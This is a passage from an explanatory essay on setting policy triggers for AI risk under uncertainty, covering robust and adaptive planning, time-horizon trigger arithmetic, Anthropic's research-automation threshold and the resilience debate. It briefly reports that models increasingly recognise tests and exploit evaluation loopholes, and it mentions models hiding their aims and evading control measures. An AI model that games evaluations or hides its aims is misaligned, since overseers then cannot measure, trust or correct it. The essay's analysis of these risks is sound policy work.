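2. Run each plan through many combinations of the uncertain quantities, often thousands, without saying how likely any of them is.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. Find out what the futures with the largest regrets have in common.
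5. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again.
6. Show the decision-makers which weaknesses remain, and let them judge whether those are worth paying to remove.

In the table above, being ready exactly on time costs nothing, so each entry is also a regret. The largest regret is 22 for the plan to be ready in 2028, 70 for the 2035 plan and 220 for the 2050 plan. The 2028 plan is the most robust, but it does badly if the danger arrives in 2050, because the government will have paid for 22 idle years.

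A fourth plan would address that weakness. The government could build only the parts that take longest by 2028, at a quarter of the upkeep, and finish the rest within a year of a warning. If the danger arrived in 2028, the defences would be a year late, at a cost of 10. With a timely warning, the plan would cost about 2 if the danger arrived in 2035 and 6 if it arrived in 2050. The largest regret falls from 22 to 10. Even if no warning came and the defences were always a year late, the largest regret would be about 16.

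The method still requires judgment, because an analyst has to choose which futures to run. It can't expose a plan's weakness in a future that nobody thought of, but including every imaginable catastrophe could justify almost any expense.

### Adaptive planning

The fourth plan works best with a warning, and somebody has to specify in advance what counts as one. Warren Walker and two colleagues described a way to do this in 2001, which is now known as adaptive planning:

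1. Define success, and choose the first actions.
2. List the ways in which those actions could fail.
3. Take cheap precautions now against the most likely failures.
4. Choose what to monitor, and fix a trigger for each item, meaning an indicator value at which a planned action begins.
5. Prepare that action in advance, including the money and legal powers it needs.
6. Watch the indicators, act when one reaches its trigger, and reconsider the whole plan if its assumptions fail.

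Marjolijn Haasnoot, Walker and colleagues extended the method in 2013 by mapping sequences of actions. They estimate the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough and which other actions would still be possible then. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses this idea. Its planners work back from the sea level at which the present defences become inadequate, allowing for the years it takes to build new ones, so they don't need to know in which year the sea will reach a given height.

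Fixing a trigger early makes it harder to move once acting has become inconvenient. It also commits people to an indicator that may later prove misleading, so the last step allows for revision. Work on AI policy has begun to draw on this field. Both *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cite its standard handbook, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. But AI capability may advance too quickly to leave time for a response, whereas the sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a barrier.

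### A permanent watch for surprises

The US Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research office asked the National Research Council how to get warnings about technology in general. The council's committee concluded in 2010 that the usual forecasting methods were "generally incapable of predicting extreme scenarios". Methods that rely only on historical data favour gradual change, so the committee wanted forecasters to examine unlikely outcomes as well. The committee judged forecasting more by whether it reduced surprise than by whether it predicted the future correctly.

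A National Research Council committee proposed a "persistent" forecast, which its operators would update continuously instead of publishing once. The committee divided the work into eight steps. The operators would first settle the system's goals, scope and forecasting methods. They would then gather information, rank technologies by likely impact and closeness, and decide which signals to track and at what thresholds. The last three steps were to improve the tools for spotting unusual readings, help decision-makers shift resources as probabilities changed, and check old forecasts against events. The committee wanted contributions from the public as well as experts, because experts can miss solutions from neighbouring fields. It also wanted more young researchers, whom forecasters tend to overlook in favour of established ones.

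The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) gives a useful test for triggers. It defines a signpost as a possible future event that is both "recognizable" and "actionable", meaning that reasonable people would agree on whether it had happened and that it would matter enough for an organisation to make a decision in response. A signpost can be a threshold on a measurement, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. For electric cars, the report suggests working out how expensive petrol and how cheap batteries would have to become before drivers switched.

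The early systems had trouble lasting. *Popular Science* magazine's prediction market had more than 37,000 users at its peak but closed in 2009 after two years. The sponsors' own system, X2, had not yet produced enough data for the committee to analyse.

Scanning everything would also produce an enormous number of false leads. The committee calculated that comparing every pair in a data set of a million items could take a trillion computations, so it advised choosing priorities before collecting data. Computing is much cheaper now, but a million unrelated series still form about 500 billion distinct pairs, and a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would find a connection in about 25 billion of them.

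### Working out a trigger

A trigger has to come early enough for the preparation to finish. If a capability grows exponentially,

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that danger begins when AI reaches a time horizon of 1,000 hours, which is about six months of full-time work. Preparation takes 12 months, and the horizon doubles every four months. It will double three times in those 12 months, so preparation must start when the horizon is 1,000 ÷ 8, or 125 hours.

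That figure is right only if both the measurement and the growth rate are right. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, preparation must start when the measured horizon is about 62 hours. If the doubling time could also fall to two months, the horizon could double six times during the preparation instead of three, so preparation must start when the measured horizon is about 8 hours.

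Preparation time matters as much as the growth rate. The next table leaves out measurement error.

| Preparation time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 125 hours | 354 hours | 552 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 125 hours | 305 hours |
| 24 months | 15 minutes | 16 hours | 93 hours |

If preparation takes 24 months, the trigger could be anywhere from 15 minutes to 93 hours, so it is hardly usable. If preparation takes six months, the range is 125 to 552 hours. An organisation that can't improve its forecast may still be able to act faster, for instance by signing contracts or getting legal authority in advance.

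Preparation time should also include the delay before anyone sees the measurement. If measurements come out every three months, a model could pass the trigger just after one and go unnoticed until the next, so the 125-hour trigger would need to be lowered to about 74 hours. Outsiders face a further delay because developers use some models internally before releasing them.

The 1,000-hour figure is the hardest to justify. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually do months-long work together. Kwa notes that a three-year horizon could mean an AI that works for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or one that does the whole job alone, and researchers can't use the present tasks to tell which. The right success rate is also unclear. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring horizons at a 99 percent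 success rate would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

A test can also miss a danger that already exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A trigger based on one test score might therefore never go off, so a sensible plan would have a second trigger based on different evidence, such as incidents in real use.

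### Alarms that come too early or too late

Allowing for every error makes false alarms more likely. On the figures above, the best models passed the 8-hour trigger in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If the horizon is now about 40 hours and doubles every four months, and the danger begins at 1,000 hours, that alarm came nearly two and a half years early.

Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false alarms. If preparation costs $1 billion and prevents $50 billion of damage when the danger is real, it is worth the money as long as at least one alarm in 50 is real. But officials who have seen ten false alarms may ignore the eleventh, and some precautions, such as keeping a useful medical model from doctors, do harm beyond the money spent. Planners can reduce both problems by having early triggers prompt actions that are cheap and easy to reverse.

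| Measured horizon | Errors it allows for | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Twofold measurement error and a two-month doubling time | Assign staff, write the plan, test for the danger directly |
| 62 hours | Twofold measurement error | Order what takes longest to deliver, and recruit specialists |
| 125 hours | None | Start everything else |

Starting from 40 hours and doubling every four months, the best models would reach the second trigger in less than three months and the third in about seven.

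All three could be far too early if the danger depends on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons estimated from how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the horizon doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would reach 1,000 hours about 20 months after the benchmark horizon did. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. The internal figures may partly reflect which tasks staff choose to give an AI, so they could understate its abilities. Danger from a model that breaks into computer systems might also depend more on well-defined tasks than on messy office work.

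A trigger based on gross domestic product (GDP) has the opposite fault of responding too late. With the yearly variation assumed earlier, detecting even a three-percentage-point rise in growth takes about two years, and preparation takes another 12 months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double nine times in those three years, growing 512-fold. To give enough warning of a 1,000-hour horizon, growth would therefore have to start rising when the horizon was about two hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon close to that in April 2025, but American growth still looked ordinary in July 2026.

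GDP or employment can still be a good trigger if the harm is economic and a government can repair it afterwards. For example, extra unemployment benefits can start when unemployment rises, because a late payment still helps.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, includes a trigger of this general kind, a threshold for AI that automates research and development. The company reaches the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

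The policy requires the pace of progress to be double each of two baselines. One is the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

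The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects this doubling. Expectation matters because measured progress lags behind the research that produced it. Suppose the pace rises steadily over two years from its old rate to three times that rate. It reaches twice the old rate after 12 months, but the average over the previous year doesn't reach that level until 18 months, when the current pace is already 2.5 times the old one.

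Anthropic had some reason to doubt that it would notice in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's account changed in the filings for its share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
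| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But the threshold does poorly on the National Research Council's first test, that reasonable people would agree on whether it had been reached. METR thinks the company could plausibly have crossed it by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Four days before the determination, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's main estimate of the acceleration could not have settled the question,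 because the threshold of two is near the middle of the estimate's range.

A warning based on expectations comes earlier but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. A company that has promised to act on its own forecast can also delay acting by forecasting less acceleration, and outsiders who can't see the forecast would find that hard to detect.

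It is also unclear how much Anthropic will do once the threshold is met. At that point, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal teams that find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. These plans are substantial, but the company describes its roadmap goals as public aims, not hard commitments. After announcing that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

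Anthropic's stronger recommendations, including security good enough to resist most hacking by well-resourced states, are for the whole industry. It says it can't promise to follow them alone, because if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies might set the pace. Its earlier policy had promised enough protection whatever competitors did. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. In a personal commentary also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone involved in the change expects some people to be upset by the move away from binding promises, but notes that Anthropic could always revise those promises.

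The threshold may also come too late for preparation that takes a year. In Anthropic's example, an 81-fold yearly gain with computing still growing threefold requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress at the old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old pace. She assumes that algorithmic progress depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. To double or triple the pace through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra estimates that the productivity gain needed today is about tenfold. That is well above the fourfold gain implied by Todd's conversion, and Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

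Cotra writes that if such gains feed on one another, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though a shortage of computing power or good ideas could prevent this. This possibility is why a planner should consider a two-month doubling time, roughly what twice the present pace would produce. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR warned that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, like the lower triggers in the example above.

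### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The 2025 edition of their report had stressed sudden leaps in AI and warned, in a passage that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible".

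Anthropic's policy illustrates the danger of acting early. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. A legislature that had written the first version into law would have locked in a system of safety levels that Anthropic no longer uses to organise its recommendations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire.

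It nevertheless rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It proposes that developers prepare now for severe risks from capabilities that may come soon, and defer other risks until they know more about the capabilities involved. Some of the deferred worries may prove unfounded. This approach resembles adaptive planning and has the same weakness, because it relies on safety research to reveal the deferred risks before they cause harm.

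Waiting for clear evidence looks worst when the risk is loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of this outcome especially contested. But if the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical work and new institutions for testing and oversight. If progress is very rapid and models hide their aims, clear evidence might arrive too late for that work. Waiting may not produce good evidence at all if models learn to recognise tests.

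*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) challenges a different part of the case for delay. It agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that postponing transparency and accountability rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, because those rules would help to produce it. This is persuasive for requirements such as incident reports and outside audits, which are less burdensome than a ban and easy to repeal. The argument doesn't show that a government should restrict a model before it has the evidence. Transparency also has drawbacks. For example, Anthropic withheld information that it said could speed up its rivals.

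### Resilience instead of forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would base policy on forecasts as little as possible. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There is no suitable reference class, no tested theory for deriving a figure, and no track record showing that people who forecast ordinary events well can forecast this one. A government that restricts people's freedom because of such an estimate is therefore relying on a guess.

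In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and hospitals or banks can prepare to keep working when a system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to letting only a few companies control powerful models. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies and the protection would fail once a model leaked. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

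Their approach gets some support from METR's finding that disclosed software flaws rose much faster in 2026 than flaws known to have been exploited. This could mean that defenders were benefiting first, although attacks can also take longer to come to light.

One reply is that building resilience requires forecasts too. A government can't strengthen everything at once, so it has to judge which threats are likely and when. Training enough security staff or building vaccine factories takes years, and the trigger formula applies to these measures as much as to restrictions on AI. A decision not to restrict a model also depends on beliefs about the risk, even if nobody puts a number on them. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change is itself a forecast. They can answer that it concerns the use of AI, not its abilities, and the ordinary growth figures of 2026 are consistent with it so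 far.

A stronger objection is that people might be unable to recover from losing control of AI systems. Resilience assumes that people are still in charge after the damage and able to repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the danger would take this form. They think companies can keep control with methods that other industries already use, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. Their critics doubt that these methods would work against a system that plans better than the people watching it.

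The two positions overlap more in practice than in theory. Kapoor helped to write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan advised on it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor also welcomed METR's new tests of open-ended work and called for much more testing of this kind. Under robust decision making, better monitoring, incident reporting and stronger computer security cause little regret if AI develops slowly and help if it develops quickly. Restrictions on developing or releasing models are harder to judge, because imposing them could cause large regret if AI develops slowly and safely, and so could forgoing them if it doesn't. Planners who follow the same method will still reach different answers if they disagree about which of these futures is plausible enough to include.
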